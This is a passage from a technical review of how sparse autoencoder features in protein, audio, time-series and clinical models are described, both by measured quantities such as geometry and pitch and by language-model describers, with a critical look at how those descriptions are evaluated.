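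Most SAE features are active at very few positions, so researchers often try to predict only whether a feature is active. A classifier scores each position using its descriptors, and researchers rank the positions from highest score to lowest. At each active position in this ranking, they compute the precision so far, then average these precisions. The average estimates the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). It equals 1 if all the active positions come first. For a random order, it is roughly the share of positions that are active.

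Suppose a feature is active at 1,000 of 100,000 residues, so a random ranking has a PR-AUC of about 0.01. A classifier ranks the residues so that every tenth one is active until all 1,000 have been found. The precision is 0.1 at every active residue, so the PR-AUC is 0.1, ten times the chance level. Randomly shuffling the activity would almost never give a score that high, so the association is highly significant. But the feature is inactive at nine out of ten residues near the top of the list, so the descriptors describe it badly even though they are related to it.

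### The shape of a protein around each residue

In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) tried to predict features of the 8-million-parameter ESM-2 from the local geometry of proteins. They trained an SAE with 10,240 features on each of layers 2, 4 and 6. ESM-2 takes only a protein's sequence as input, so they got the proteins' shapes from a public database of three-dimensional structures that the program AlphaFold predicted from sequences.

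They reduced each structure to one point per residue and computed 44 descriptors for a window of 21 residues around each point. One descriptor, curvature, is ‖Tᵢ₋₁ × Tᵢ‖ at residue i, where Tᵢ is a vector of length 1 pointing from residue i − 1 to residue i + 1. This is the sine of the angle between neighbouring directions, so it is 0 where the chain runs straight and 1 where it turns at a right angle. Other descriptors measure how much the chain twists, how flat the window is, and how far apart its ends are compared with its length along the chain. Contact counts give the number of residues outside the window within 8 or 12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of its centre. Five of the 44 descriptors are chemical rather than geometric and give the share of residues of a certain type, such as charged or water-repelling ones.

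The procedure for each feature was as follows.

1. Take up to 500 of the proteins on which the feature is most active, and count it as active at a residue if its activation there is in the top fifth of its non-zero values.
2. Train a classifier to predict the active residues from the 44 descriptors. The classifier adds up the results of 80 small decision trees, each of which sorts residues by at most three yes-or-no tests in a row.
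3. Compute the PR-AUC of its predictions.
4. Shuffle the active labels among the residues of each protein 100 times, and compute the PR-AUC each time. This keeps the number of active residues in a protein the same but breaks any link with its shape.
5. Count the feature as significantly associated with geometry if the real score stands out from the shuffled ones, after a correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5%.

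The table gives the share of features that passed, and how well geometry predicted those features in 10,000 other proteins.

| Layer | Features significantly associated with geometry | Of these, PR-AUC below 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.4% | 95.2% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 92.8% | 81.7% | 12.2% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 94.5% | 91.9% | 6.5% | 1.6% |

The two kinds of result are compatible because the typical feature is active at only about 1% of residues. The median score under shuffling was 0.007, so a classifier can beat it with a PR-AUC of a few hundredths. Significance also cannot separate weak descriptions from strong ones, because the smallest possible p-value with 100 shuffles is 1/101, and features with PR-AUCs of 0.05 and 0.95 can both reach it.

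The test is easy to pass, as its results for position show. Between 62% and 79% of features were significantly associated with a residue's position along the chain, such as being in the first tenth of the protein. Few biologists would accept position as an explanation of most of what ESM-2 has learned.

Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this and focus on features with a PR-AUC above 0.3, which make up about 4% of all features in layer 2, 17% in layer 4 and 8% in layer 6. These figures are the right comparison for the under 20% of features that Simon and Zou labelled using Swiss-Prot, because that labelling also required a strong match. Using the 84% to 94% figures instead would make geometry look several times more powerful than it is.

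The weak associations are probably still real. Shuffling the labels without retraining the classifier could be too lenient a test, since a classifier with 44 inputs can fit some noise. But when Setlur and colleagues retrained it for every shuffle in layer 4, the number of significant features fell by only about 0.3%. They also got similar results on a 35-million-parameter ESM-2. For the features that geometry predicts well, the classifiers relied overwhelmingly on the shape of the chain and hardly at all on the five chemical descriptors.

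Geometry is more impressive at telling apart features that share a database label. Four features in layer 4 match the InterPro entry "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", so they would look like duplicates to a biologist who had only the label. In one protein with this domain, the first is active at both ends of a region rich in helices, the second in the middle of that region, the third on the stretches that connect it to the next group of helices, and the fourth on that next group. All four features had a PR-AUC above 0.65.

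To count such cases, Setlur and colleagues compared the weights that each feature's classifier gave to the descriptors. They called two features distinguishable if these weights had a cosine similarity below 0.5. By this rule, 59% of the features with shared labels were distinguishable by geometry in layer 2, 78% in layer 4 and 69% in layer 6. The rule is rough because the weights show which descriptors a classifier uses but not which values indicate the feature. A feature for sharp bends and a feature for straight stretches could both depend on curvature and count as the same. The rule could also separate two features that respond to the same shape, because many of the descriptors overlap and the two classifiers could use different ones to identify it.

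Researchers can also apply measured descriptions to proteins that have no annotations. Metagenomic proteins come from DNA that researchers collect in bulk from soil, seawater and similar places, and most belong to organisms that nobody has studied. Setlur and colleagues applied the classifiers they had trained on Swiss-Prot proteins, unchanged, to 50,000 metagenomic families. In layer 6, 91% of the features were active somewhere in these families, but only 420 of the 10,240 had a median PR-AUC above 0.5. At least one feature scored above 0.5 in 8,108 families (16%), which together contain about 1.6 million sequences. One feature, which tracks strongly twisted sheets, scored 0.62 on Swiss-Prot and 0.73 on six metagenomic families. The method therefore offers little for most of these families, but for about a sixth of them it gives biologists a local shape to start from when a database search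 may find nothing.

A possible weakness is that the structures are themselves predictions. If AlphaFold and ESM-2 make similar mistakes, a feature could match AlphaFold's geometry without matching the real protein. Setlur and colleagues repeated the scoring on seven proteins with experimentally determined structures, and the PR-AUC never changed by more than about 0.03. But for five of them, the predicted and measured structures differed by less than half an ångström, so little change was expected. The metagenomic results are more vulnerable to this problem because AlphaFold is less confident about those proteins.

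A model that produces structures itself avoids this problem. *FoldSAE* (2025) reports measurements made directly on the protein backbones that such a model generates, covering the type of local structure, such as helix or sheet, and the surface area that surrounding liquid can reach. Steering towards features linked to a large exposed area changed the exposed area of the generated proteins, so the measurement described something the features control.

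Setlur and colleagues tried a similar check on ESM-2. This model doesn't output a structure, but it does yield a contact map, which predicts which pairs of residues lie close together. For feature 373 in layer 4, the most useful descriptor was the average distance along the chain between a residue and its close neighbours in space. They ablated the feature in 20 proteins, in 11 steps from no removal to full removal, and the matching property of the contact map shifted roughly in proportion. The direction of the effect is unclear, because predicted contacts at intermediate distances decreased according to the paper's text but increased according to the plot's caption. In a wider test on 200 features and 947 proteins, ablating a feature often shifted the contact-map property matching its descriptor more than ablating a comparably sparse control feature did. This is preliminary evidence that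 ESM-2 uses some of these features for what the descriptors measure.

### Pitch, loudness and timbre

Sound suits this approach because acousticians have long had standard ways to measure it. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) used measurements because music generators work on compressed audio, in which a single token has no obvious meaning, and because models that describe sound in words were not yet reliable enough to label the features.

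They trained SAEs on the compressed representations of three systems: EnCodec, WavTokenizer, and the encoder of the song generator DiffRhythm. They measured pitch, loudness and spectral centroid in about 31 hours of chorales, pop singing, drums, guitar and piano. The centroid, a sound's average frequency weighted by energy, stood in for timbre because sounds with a high centroid seem bright. They divided pitch into 66 semitones, and loudness and centroid into 20 equal steps each. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the correct step from the SAE features.

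In a linear classifier, the evidence for step k is a sum over features, with feature j contributing its activation times a weight, Wₖⱼfⱼ, so anyone can look up which features count towards the note C5 and by how much. The classifier got the pitch right 75% to 87% of the time on all three systems. It got loudness right 56% to 63% of the time on EnCodec, but only 17% to 49% on the other two. It got timbre right 17% to 46% of the time across the three systems.

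If all steps were equally common, guessing would be right 1.5% of the time for pitch and 5% for the others, so all of these results beat chance. The real margin is uncertain because some steps are much more common than others in music, and Paek and colleagues don't report the accuracy of always guessing the most common one. They also don't report how well the same classifier does on the compressed audio without an SAE. Pitch may have been just as easy to predict from that audio, in which case the pitch result would be due to the encoder rather than the SAE.

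In the protein study, Setlur and colleagues tested how well descriptors predict each feature, so each feature has its own score. Paek and colleagues instead predicted each descriptor from all the features together. Their 87% accuracy for pitch could come from a few dozen features that carry pitch, while thousands of others have nothing to do with pitch, loudness or timbre. The result shows that the SAE's features contain a familiar quantity, but not how much of their content is familiar.

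The weights are useful for control. Adding the weights for C5 to the features of a chorale recording moved its pitch towards that note and left loudness and timbre largely unchanged. Paek and colleagues also tracked pitch, timbre and loudness, without needing to name any features, as DiffRhythm turned noise into music in 32 steps for 500 text prompts. Pitch settled first, around step 21, then timbre, and loudness was still changing at the end.

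In *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, McCallum and Grierson (2026) found correlations that were statistically significant but weak, as in the protein study. They examined individual neurons, without an SAE, in three versions of the sound generator RAVE that they had trained on strings, drums and vocals. They correlated each neuron's activation with pitch, tempo, spectral centroid and spectral bandwidth (how widely a sound's energy is spread over frequencies), using up to 500 recordings at a time. In natural recordings, 73% of neurons correlated above the chance threshold with at least three of the four quantities. But the average correlation was 0.20 for pitch and tempo, 0.27 for bandwidth and 0.31 for the centroid, so the typical neuron shares less than a tenth of its variation with any one of them.

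With 500 recordings, a correlation of about 0.09 passes the threshold. If every quantity that passed became a label, most neurons in RAVE would have three or four labels, and none would describe them well. The information is present but spread over many neurons. When McCallum and Grierson trained a small neural network on all the neurons in a layer together, it accounted for 38% of the variation in pitch and 76% in the centroid. But a probe this flexible may compute a quantity that RAVE never computes.

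In their tests with artificial sounds, the average correlation rose to 0.45 for pure tones that differed only in pitch, and was 0.76 for pulses that differed only in tempo. When only one thing varies, any neuron that reacts to the change at all will correlate with it. Mishra named the features of Chronos by their correlations on artificial time series, so some of those names may also fit less well on real data.

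### Time series and their small vocabulary

Statisticians usually describe a time series as a trend plus a repeating seasonal cycle plus a remainder. They have a few more words for sudden events, such as "spike" or "level shift", and one or two for how noisy the series is. People who work with time series share little vocabulary beyond this. Richer words, such as "rush hour" or "heatwave", refer to what produced the data, and a forecasting model often gets the numbers without that information. A morning peak in electricity use can look exactly like a peak in web traffic. The shape of the curve is what the fields have in common, and people have never needed many words for such shapes because they can plot them.

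The lists of descriptors are short. Mishra used ten properties and *TSAE* uses eight, while Simon and Zou had 433 protein concepts. Mishra's ten properties were still enough to tell the layers of Chronos apart. The early layers had mostly frequency features, and the middle of the encoder had features for sudden changes.

The SAE in *TSAE* works on PatchTST, a forecasting model that cuts each variable's history into short patches and treats each patch as a token. The SAE has some features shared by all variables and others specific to one variable, so a single feature doesn't have to represent different patterns in, say, temperature and load. It computes whether a feature is present separately from how strong it is, which avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. A training penalty also discourages features from changing abruptly between neighbouring patches that look alike.

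The accompanying protocol, TSEVAL, has no single test for whether a feature is meaningful. It has six separate checks, each for a different claim:

- whether the SAE rebuilds the model's activations
- whether a feature is active in a coherent set of variables and situations
- whether its strength follows one of eight measured shapes, such as slope or volatility
- whether removing it changes the forecast
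- whether subtracting the same direction from the model's own activations, without going through the SAE, has the same effect
- whether the features add anything to simpler methods that score the importance of each input

A feature can pass one check and fail another, and the rule is to claim only what the relevant check supports.

The separation is needed because an SAE can evidently become more faithful to the model without its features becoming easier to describe. On three datasets of readings from electrical transformers, the new SAE preserved the forecasts best of five designs, with an error 4.3% to 26.4% below the runner-up's. But its features were not the best match for measured shapes on any of the three. Their average correlation with the best-fitting shape was 0.54 on one dataset, against 0.65 for a plain L1 SAE, and 0.57 on another, against 0.75 for the best rival.

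On a fourth dataset, of weather readings, all five designs had correlations of only 0.31 or 0.32, even though the protocol inflates the score by picking the best of eight shapes for each feature. PatchTST may be using patterns in the weather that none of the eight shapes captures, and *TSAE* acknowledges that hand-designed shapes can miss meanings specific to a field.

Individual features can track measured quantities more closely. In a case study, two shared features correlated with the steepness of the curve at 0.74 and 0.72, and two single-variable features correlated with volatility at 0.60. These features were chosen because they correlated well, so they show what is possible and don't represent the average. Removing a selected shared feature shifted the forecast at least twice as much as removing a control feature that was active about as often. For the single-variable features, the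 ratio was 2.97 on one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 on the others.

### Features with a time window and a list of variables

Hospital data has a much larger vocabulary, because every variable already has a medical name. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses these names to build a description into each feature. It studies models that predict death, readmission or a long stay from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using up to 135 variables such as blood pressure, laboratory values and drugs. Each of the SAE's 1,280 features consists of a short list of weighted variables and up to four time windows, called "islands", in which the feature can be active. A second network picks out the features and windows that matter most for a given patient's prediction.

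Yeo and colleagues judge whether features are meaningful partly by their effect on predictions. They replaced the readings that an explanation ranked as most important with the same patient's nearest other readings, and measured how far the prediction moved. On four of five models, replacing the readings their method ranked highest moved the prediction more than replacing those ranked highest by any competing method. On one of these models, the average change was 0.086, against 0.063 for the runner-up. On the fifth model, the change was 0.016 for their method and 0.071 for the best one. They attribute this to that model's mixing of information from different variables, which leaves little that an SAE organised by variable can use.

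They also tested whether features are associated with real outcomes. Of 479 features active in more than 1% of patients, 385 were significantly associated with death, 223 with a higher risk and 162 with a lower one. With 28,626 hospital stays, even a slight difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the effect is again more informative. When one feature was active, the odds of death were 6.63 times as high as when it was not. That feature combines slow refilling of the small blood vessels, high lactate and a drug that raises blood pressure, which any intensive-care doctor would recognise as shock.

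Other features are harder to accept as single concepts. A feature for severe acidosis (a build-up of acid in the blood) includes a type of insulin, perhaps only because diabetic patients often have acidosis. A feature for stable circulation gives weight to a heart-failure marker that nobody had measured in any of the example patients.

The features are readable largely because of the method's design, which rewards each feature during training for keeping to the variables of one organ system. When Yeo and colleagues removed the time windows and the organ systems, the share of features' weight that fell within one system dropped from 91.9% to 36.9%, but the explanations captured the model's predictions almost as well as before. The medical groupings are therefore a convenient way to present what the model uses, but they are not evidence that the model itself divides patients up by organ.

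Describing a feature by its three main variables leaves out much of what determines when it is active. Yeo and colleagues retrained the SAE from other random starts and paired up similar features. In 77% of pairs, the two features shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% of random pairs. But the correlation between paired features' activations across patients was only 0.41, so two features can have nearly the same description and respond to rather different patients.

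### What the choice of measurements leaves out

Measurements improve on labels for concepts that have no name but consist of familiar quantities in an unfamiliar combination. Even if each of Setlur and colleagues' 44 descriptors could only be high or low, there would be 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion, combinations, and biologists have words for very few of them. A feature that picks out an unnamed combination would have no match in any database, but a classifier could describe it accurately.

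Measured quantities cannot describe patterns that depend on something they leave out. The protein descriptors include the share of charged residues in a window but not their order, so a feature for alternating charges would score poorly unless the alternation also affected the shape of the chain. Paek and colleagues sorted pitch into Western semitones, so a feature for the smaller intervals of other musical traditions would have no matching category. They also assigned one pitch to each moment, although a four-part chorale has four. In each case, someone decided beforehand which differences to measure, much as a database curator decides which differences to name.

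A description based on measured quantities comes with a score for how well they predict the feature, and a low score, such as a PR-AUC of 0.1, shows that most of the feature's behaviour is unexplained. When a feature gets its label from a database match that passes the cut-off, readers tend to forget how good the match was. If a feature reappears in every training run and affects the model's output, but no descriptor predicts it, researchers have a good reason to look for a quantity they haven't thought of measuring.

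A person may learn little about a feature even from a classifier that predicts it with a good score. A set of 80 trees with up to eight end points each can contain 640 separate outcomes, too many for anyone to understand as one idea. Setlur and colleagues report which descriptors matter most to their classifiers, which helps, but most biologists could not picture "mean sequence separation at 12 ångströms". It would be useful to know how the score grows with the number of descriptors allowed. A feature can be explained in a sentence if two descriptors predict it almost as well as 44, but not if it needs all 44.

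In practice, people still give names to features described by measured quantities. Yeo and colleagues had a language model write a medical label for each feature from its variables, its time windows and example patients. Four experienced clinicians rated 30 of these labels. The average ratings were 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5, though the clinicians often disagreed about individual labels. Some low-scoring labels named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the variables were not enough to distinguish one kind of shock from another. The researchers then compared written explanations of individual predictions. Both a language model and the clinicians judged explanations based on the features better than those based on lists of important readings. That advantage largely disappeared when the researchers removed the labels but kept the variables and time windows.

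## Descriptions written by language models

Unlike a database or a list of descriptors, a language model can describe almost anything, even a pattern with no established name. It can also describe thousands of features that nobody has time to examine. But when researchers ask what a feature responds to, the model nearly always gives an answer, even if the feature is noise or the examples contain too little information to tell. Each description is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it is harder than generating it.

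### How automated interpretation works

In automated interpretation, a language model, called the describer, studies a feature's strongest examples in place of a person and writes down what they have in common. Researchers then test the description on examples the describer has not seen. The method dates from 2023, when Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2.

The test usually takes one of these forms:

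- In simulation, a language model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation at every token of a new input. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.
- In detection, a language model reads the description and rates how well each of a set of examples fits it. The feature is active in some of the examples and inactive in the rest. A common score, AUROC, is the chance that an active example gets a higher rating than an inactive one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect description.
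- In an intruder test, there is no description. A language model sees several examples of the feature at work and one that does not belong, and picks the odd one out.

A low score in simulation or detection can mean either that the feature is incoherent or that the description is wrong. Suppose a feature is active on words that rhyme with "blue", and the describer proposes "short words". The score will be low even though the feature is coherent. The intruder test doesn't use a describer, but the judge still has to notice what the examples share.

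GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons had an average simulation score of only about 0.15. Later in 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, an early critique by Huang and colleagues, tested such explanations against two standards. If a neuron represents years, it should be active on all mentions of years and on nothing else, and changing it should change how the model handles years. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates by the first standard and little or no causal effect by the second. Part of the problem is that a describer given only a neuron's strongest activations gets no examples of the many mentions of years that left the neuron inactive.

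These error rates do not carry over to today's SAE features, because they come from a 2023 model's descriptions of single neurons, many of them polysemantic. Description methods have also become more thorough. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an agent that proposes, refines and ranks several hypotheses about a feature of the language model Gemma 2, whereas GPT-4 wrote one explanation per neuron and did not revise it. Huang and colleagues' two standards still apply to the highest-ranked hypothesis.

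### When the describer cannot read the data

A language model describing text features can read the same words as the network, but for proteins or sound it usually needs extra information about the input. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026), a study of the protein-folding model ESMFold, gave a reasoning model the residues that most activated each feature, along with notes on their surroundings, such as the local structure and how much of the residue is exposed to water. The reasoning model labeled 5,595 features of single residues and 2,972 features of residue pairs. A describer that works from such a summary of the protein is unlikely to find a pattern that the summary leaves out.

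For sound, the summary can consist entirely of words. In *AR&D*, Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts audio. For each feature, they picked the four clips that activated it most, had one model caption each one, and had a second model, Llama 3, name the sound that the captions had in common. Llama 3 received only the captions, so if all four clips contain the same slight echo but the captions mention only barking dogs, the feature is labeled as barking dogs.

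Still, the names were often good. Experts listened to the clips for 50 features and rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names that the same procedure produced without an SAE. Faisal and colleagues ranked clips by a feature's average activation multiplied by the share of the clip in which it was active, which favours sounds that last. The resulting names had an F1 of 0.60 against the reference labels of a sound collection, compared with 0.42 when clips were ranked by average activation alone.

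The most direct comparison between words and sounds comes from CosyVoice3, a network that reads a text prompt and then generates speech as a series of tokens, 25 per second. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*. Some of its features are active mostly on the text, some mostly on the speech, and some on both. They had Gemini 3.0 Pro label features of each kind from their five strongest examples, using marked text, one-second audio clips or a mixture. They then ran a detection test on weaker examples, with 668 features of each kind from layer 20.

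Text labels had an AUROC of 0.921, audio labels 0.653 and mixed labels 0.558, which is barely better than guessing. Text labels also scored highest in the other layers tested. The network, the SAE and the describer were the same throughout, so the gap must come from the features themselves or from how well Gemini can recognize them in audio, but the scores can't separate these explanations. A one-second clip is also an imprecise way to indicate a token that lasts 40 milliseconds.

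Gemini both wrote and scored the labels, and Koriagin and colleagues warn that its systematic mistakes could inflate the results. Using Gemini for both tasks can also lower the results, since a sound it cannot distinguish will get a bad label and then a bad score. The researchers also changed the features directly, a check that did not rely on Gemini's ability to recognise sounds. When they amplified a feature labelled as laughter-like vocal events, a separate measure of the probability of laughter in the output rose from 0.015 to 0.791.

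### An intruder test on protein features

The most careful of these studies is Jedryszek and Crook's *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Boltz-1 is an open-source program that, like AlphaFold, predicts protein structure. Jedryszek and Crook asked separately whether a feature's examples share a pattern, whether anyone can describe that pattern, and whether the description makes correct predictions. They took an SAE with 2,048 features from the middle of the model and tested 141 of the features that are active relatively rarely.

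Each trial of the intruder test gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, five 33-residue stretches of protein. In four, the feature was active on the highlighted residues. The fifth, the intruder, came from a protein chosen for a different feature. Claude also received each protein's name and up to five nearby Swiss-Prot annotations. Random guessing would identify the intruder one time in five.

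Such a test can often be passed without any knowledge of proteins if the intruder's highlights are placed at random. The genuine stretches are centred on a peak of activity, while the intruder usually has no highlight at its centre, so a program that used only the positions of the highlights could find the intruder 80% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook copied the intruder's highlights from another genuine stretch, which reduced the program's success rate to 20.4%.

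The judge can also fail for reasons unrelated to the features. At first, it scored 0.17 on 20 features that each plainly detect a single amino acid. The researchers had limited its answers to 16 tokens, too few to reason in, and their software often failed to read the answer. With 512 tokens, the score rose to 0.97. Without these easy features as a control, a low score would have looked like evidence that Boltz-1's features make no sense.

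Over 5,640 trials, the working version of the judge was right 34.3% of the time. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids were highlighted was right 36.3% of the time. The difference is small but statistically significant. With the judge, 17 of the 141 features reached the pass mark of 50%, and 16 of those 17 also reached it with the rule.

In 150 trials, the most common highlighted amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the genuine stretches. The judge had to use another cue in these trials, such as a binding site or a bend in the chain, and it was right only 15.3% of the time, no better than guessing. It had been prompted to consider amino-acid identity first, which probably made this worse. The test therefore mostly detected whether a feature responds mainly to one amino acid, and passing it is little evidence that the feature tracks structure or function. Simon and Zou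 found many such single-amino-acid features even in an ESM-2 with shuffled weights.

### Checking whether the description is true

In a separate request, Jedryszek and Crook asked the same language model to describe each feature in a sentence, again with protein names and nearby annotations in view. They split the description of each of the 17 passing features into two claims. For example, they split "Histidine in the HRD motif" into the claim that the feature responds preferentially to histidine and the claim that it responds preferentially to the histidines in HRD, a three-residue motif in the catalytic part of protein kinases.

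The second claim should be tested by comparing HRD histidines with other histidines, because any feature active only on histidines will favour HRD histidines over residues in general. This feature's preference for the motif is 4,516-fold against all residues, but the 114-fold preference against other histidines is the figure that supports the label. The feature was active on 9 of the 23 HRD motifs in the data, and on no other histidine in the proteins that contain the motif.

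All 17 claims about amino acids held, as expected, because the describer could see the highlighted letters. Of the 16 testable claims about context, 11 held. One of the failed claims was "proline at structural boundaries". The feature is active on 86.5% of all prolines, and those were slightly less likely than prolines in general to be at such boundaries. The feature simply detects proline, and the describer added the detail about boundaries. Two of the other four failures are based on only four and seven residues in the claimed context, so those claims may still be right.

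The describer had seen Swiss-Prot annotations, so checking its claims against Swiss-Prot was partly circular. Removing the proteins it had seen did not change any verdict. Removing every protein that had supplied an example for a feature, whether or not the describer had seen it, left too little data to test two features, and a third fell below the pass mark. The HRD feature was one of the two that could not be tested, and its describer had seen an annotation for the catalytic residue nearby.

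The intruder test and the check on the description can disagree in either direction. The proline feature passed the intruder test but failed the description check, which can happen when examples share an obvious pattern that the description gets wrong. Another feature scored 0.42 on the intruder test, below the pass mark, but its label, "zinc coordination", held up, with a sixfold preference for zinc-binding sites among cysteines and histidines. This can happen when a judge misses a pattern that a good description captures. A feature might also be coherent even if no available describer can put it into words, so a failed description does not show that the feature is incoherent. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from a single interpretability score.

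Jedryszek and Crook also tried to save money by testing only features that reappeared in SAEs trained from two other random starts. More than half of these stable features passed the intruder test, compared with 12% of the whole panel, but the filter dropped most of the passing features that mark functional sites. Of five such features, it kept the one for a lysine at binding sites and dropped three for zinc binding and one for the HRD histidine. It kept six of the seven features that respond to an amino acid more or less everywhere, and three of the ten that respond to one only in particular surroundings.

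Another filter, which needed no additional SAEs, kept a feature if at least half of its active residues were of one type. It retained four of the five functional sites and 14 of the 17 passing features. The researchers thought of it only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new features. Judging all 141 features cost $28.76, so a filter was hardly necessary at this scale.

In GPT-2, many unstable features together filled a region of activation space that reappeared in every run. Jedryszek and Crook looked for such a region around their zinc and HRD features and found no sign of one. A handful of features therefore match real biology but do not reliably reappear when the SAE is retrained. Five features from one layer are too few to show how common this is, but they are a reason not to require every candidate discovery to be stable across seeds. The features that disappear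 may include the specific, context-dependent ones that biologists most want.

### Labelling what MusicGen hears

Singh and colleagues had a practical reason to automate their work on MusicGen. If only 1% of the features in one of their larger SAEs were active, listening to ten clips for each active one would take about 18 hours, not counting the time needed to label them. They trained SAEs on five layers of the large and small versions of the model, using about 160,000 clips, most about ten seconds long.

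They first discarded features active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of their test clips. This left 4,697 features, 4,527 of them from the large model. Half of the total came from a single SAE on an early layer, where only 2,344 of 65,536 features remained. The filter removes many features that would be hard to interpret, but it would also remove a feature for a rare musical idea, and rare ideas are less likely to have names.

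Two systems then labelled the rest from each feature's ten strongest clips. Gemini Flash 1.5 generated its own tags and an overall description from the audio. Essentia, a set of audio classifiers, assigned tags from fixed lists of genres, moods and instruments. The researchers scored the labels with CLAP, a model that places sounds and phrases in a common space and measures how close they are. Essentia's tags generally scored higher, though the two ranges of scores overlapped considerably. Surprisingly, Flash 1.5 scored higher than three newer Gemini models. Either the older model is better at this task or CLAP is a poor measure of label quality, and the researchers acknowledge that CLAP has significant limitations.

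In a second evaluation, eighty people each heard three clips for each of ten features, chose the best of several labels, and rated their confidence that it described what the clips had in common. The average rating was 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia, which has a fixed vocabulary, and 3.19 for Gemini, which could use any words. Essentia did better even though the model being explained was chosen partly because its features might go beyond existing words.

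Singh and colleagues labelled the most interesting features by hand. Some match familiar categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others are easy to hear but have no standard name. These include the oscillating bell sounds, assorted electronic beeps and glitches, a single instrument holding a single note, and sentimental pop piano with the rigid timing of a computer-generated performance. The researchers could still describe each of these in a few words. They give four examples but no count, so the share of MusicGen's features that lack a standard name is unknown.

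The researchers also steered MusicGen towards individual features, at full strength, on the prompt "Simple melody". They counted a success if the result was closer to the feature's own top clips, according to CLAP, than the unsteered version was. Steering succeeded for 15% to 35% of features, depending on the SAE. The count has no comparison with random directions, so it is hard to know how impressive that is.

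A listening test did include that comparison. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips and chose the clip in each set that best matched an example of the feature. They picked the steered clip 66 times out of 100, and the unsteered and randomly steered clips 17 times each. The features came from the 50 that had responded best to steering, so the result shows that some features control an audible property, but it doesn't show that most do. Neither test used labels. The listeners matched sounds to sounds, so a feature without a name could pass as easily as one for taiko drums.

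### A description for each of 16,384 protein features

In May 2026, Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, released a family of protein models, including the language model ESMC by Candido and colleagues, along with many SAEs. One SAE, documented in Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, has 16,384 features, 64 of which are active at any one residue, and comes with a written description of every feature. According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, AI agents produced the descriptions by mapping features onto known biology from protein databases. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5 and that the descriptions fall into 14 categories, including structural motifs (3,096 descriptions), binding sites for small molecules (2,984) and catalytic functions (1,189).

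Lu and colleagues trained their own SAE on the same family of models, and their matching rule labelled 21.3% of its features. A matching rule can leave a feature unlabelled, but the GPT-5 agents had to describe every feature, so their 100% coverage does not mean that GPT-5 understood them all. Some of the additional descriptions may capture patterns that no database lists, and others may read well but say very little. Because the agents related features to known biology, the procedure also favours familiar concepts when a feature tracks something new. Biohub's code and model pages give no accuracy figure for the descriptions.

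Hu and colleagues used the features to predict which of 161 classes of reaction an enzyme catalyses. A simple classifier given only a list of each protein's 64 most active features got 78.9% right, compared with 80.5% for copying the answer from a similar protein found with BLAST. This is good evidence that the features carry information about function, but it doesn't test the descriptions, because the classifier never uses them.

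The descriptions of the most informative features make biochemical sense. For hydrolases, enzymes that break bonds using water, the top feature's description refers to the catalytic site in one well-known family of hydrolases. But knowing whether that feature is active removes less than 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme is a hydrolase. This figure is consistent with an accurate label, since the family is only one of many, but also with a label that is only roughly right.

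Combining the describer with other evidence is safer. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* combines machine-written descriptions with matches to more than 20 annotation sources and a structural check. The check tests whether the places where a feature is active have the same shape in different proteins. It needs no words, so it can provide evidence for a feature that the describer fails to explain. The combined method found at least 491 missing annotations.

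### How descriptions mislead

Some descriptions are true but too general to be useful. In *ESMC SAE Features*, Biohub's published list, the entry for feature 1 begins with secreted and cell-surface proteins that have exposed, flexible segments. Many proteins fit that description, and it gives a biologist little idea of where in them to look. Many scoring methods fail to catch such labels. The listeners in the MusicGen study heard only clips on which a feature was active, so they could be confident in "classical music" as a label for a feature that responds only to harpsichords. This may partly explain the advantage of the broad tags that Essentia uses. Detection tests include inactive examples, but if these come from unrelated features, "classical music" still separates harpsichords from hip-hop. To show that the label is too broad, the test needs other classical music, such as piano sonatas,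 on which the feature is inactive.

Other descriptions pick the wrong property, usually one that is easier to name and happens to accompany the right one in the top examples. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated feature to Orbits*, found a case of this kind in two models that analyse music. They shifted recordings up one semitone at a time and trained SAEs so that they could follow a feature to its counterpart one semitone higher. Some features formed rings that returned to the starting feature after 12 steps, including one ring for major chords and one for minor chords. Labelling one or a few members is enough to label the whole ring, because each step is one semitone.

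One ring of 12 features unexpectedly follows the fourth note of the major scale, which musicians call the subdominant. In a song in B-flat major, for example, the chord on E-flat activates one of the ring's features, while other chords do not. Songs in other keys show that this feature depends on the key as well as the chord. In minor keys, the ring tends to follow the major key that shares the same notes. A describer that saw only the one feature might reasonably call it "E-flat chord", and would be unlikely to think of the subdominant without seeing the other 11.

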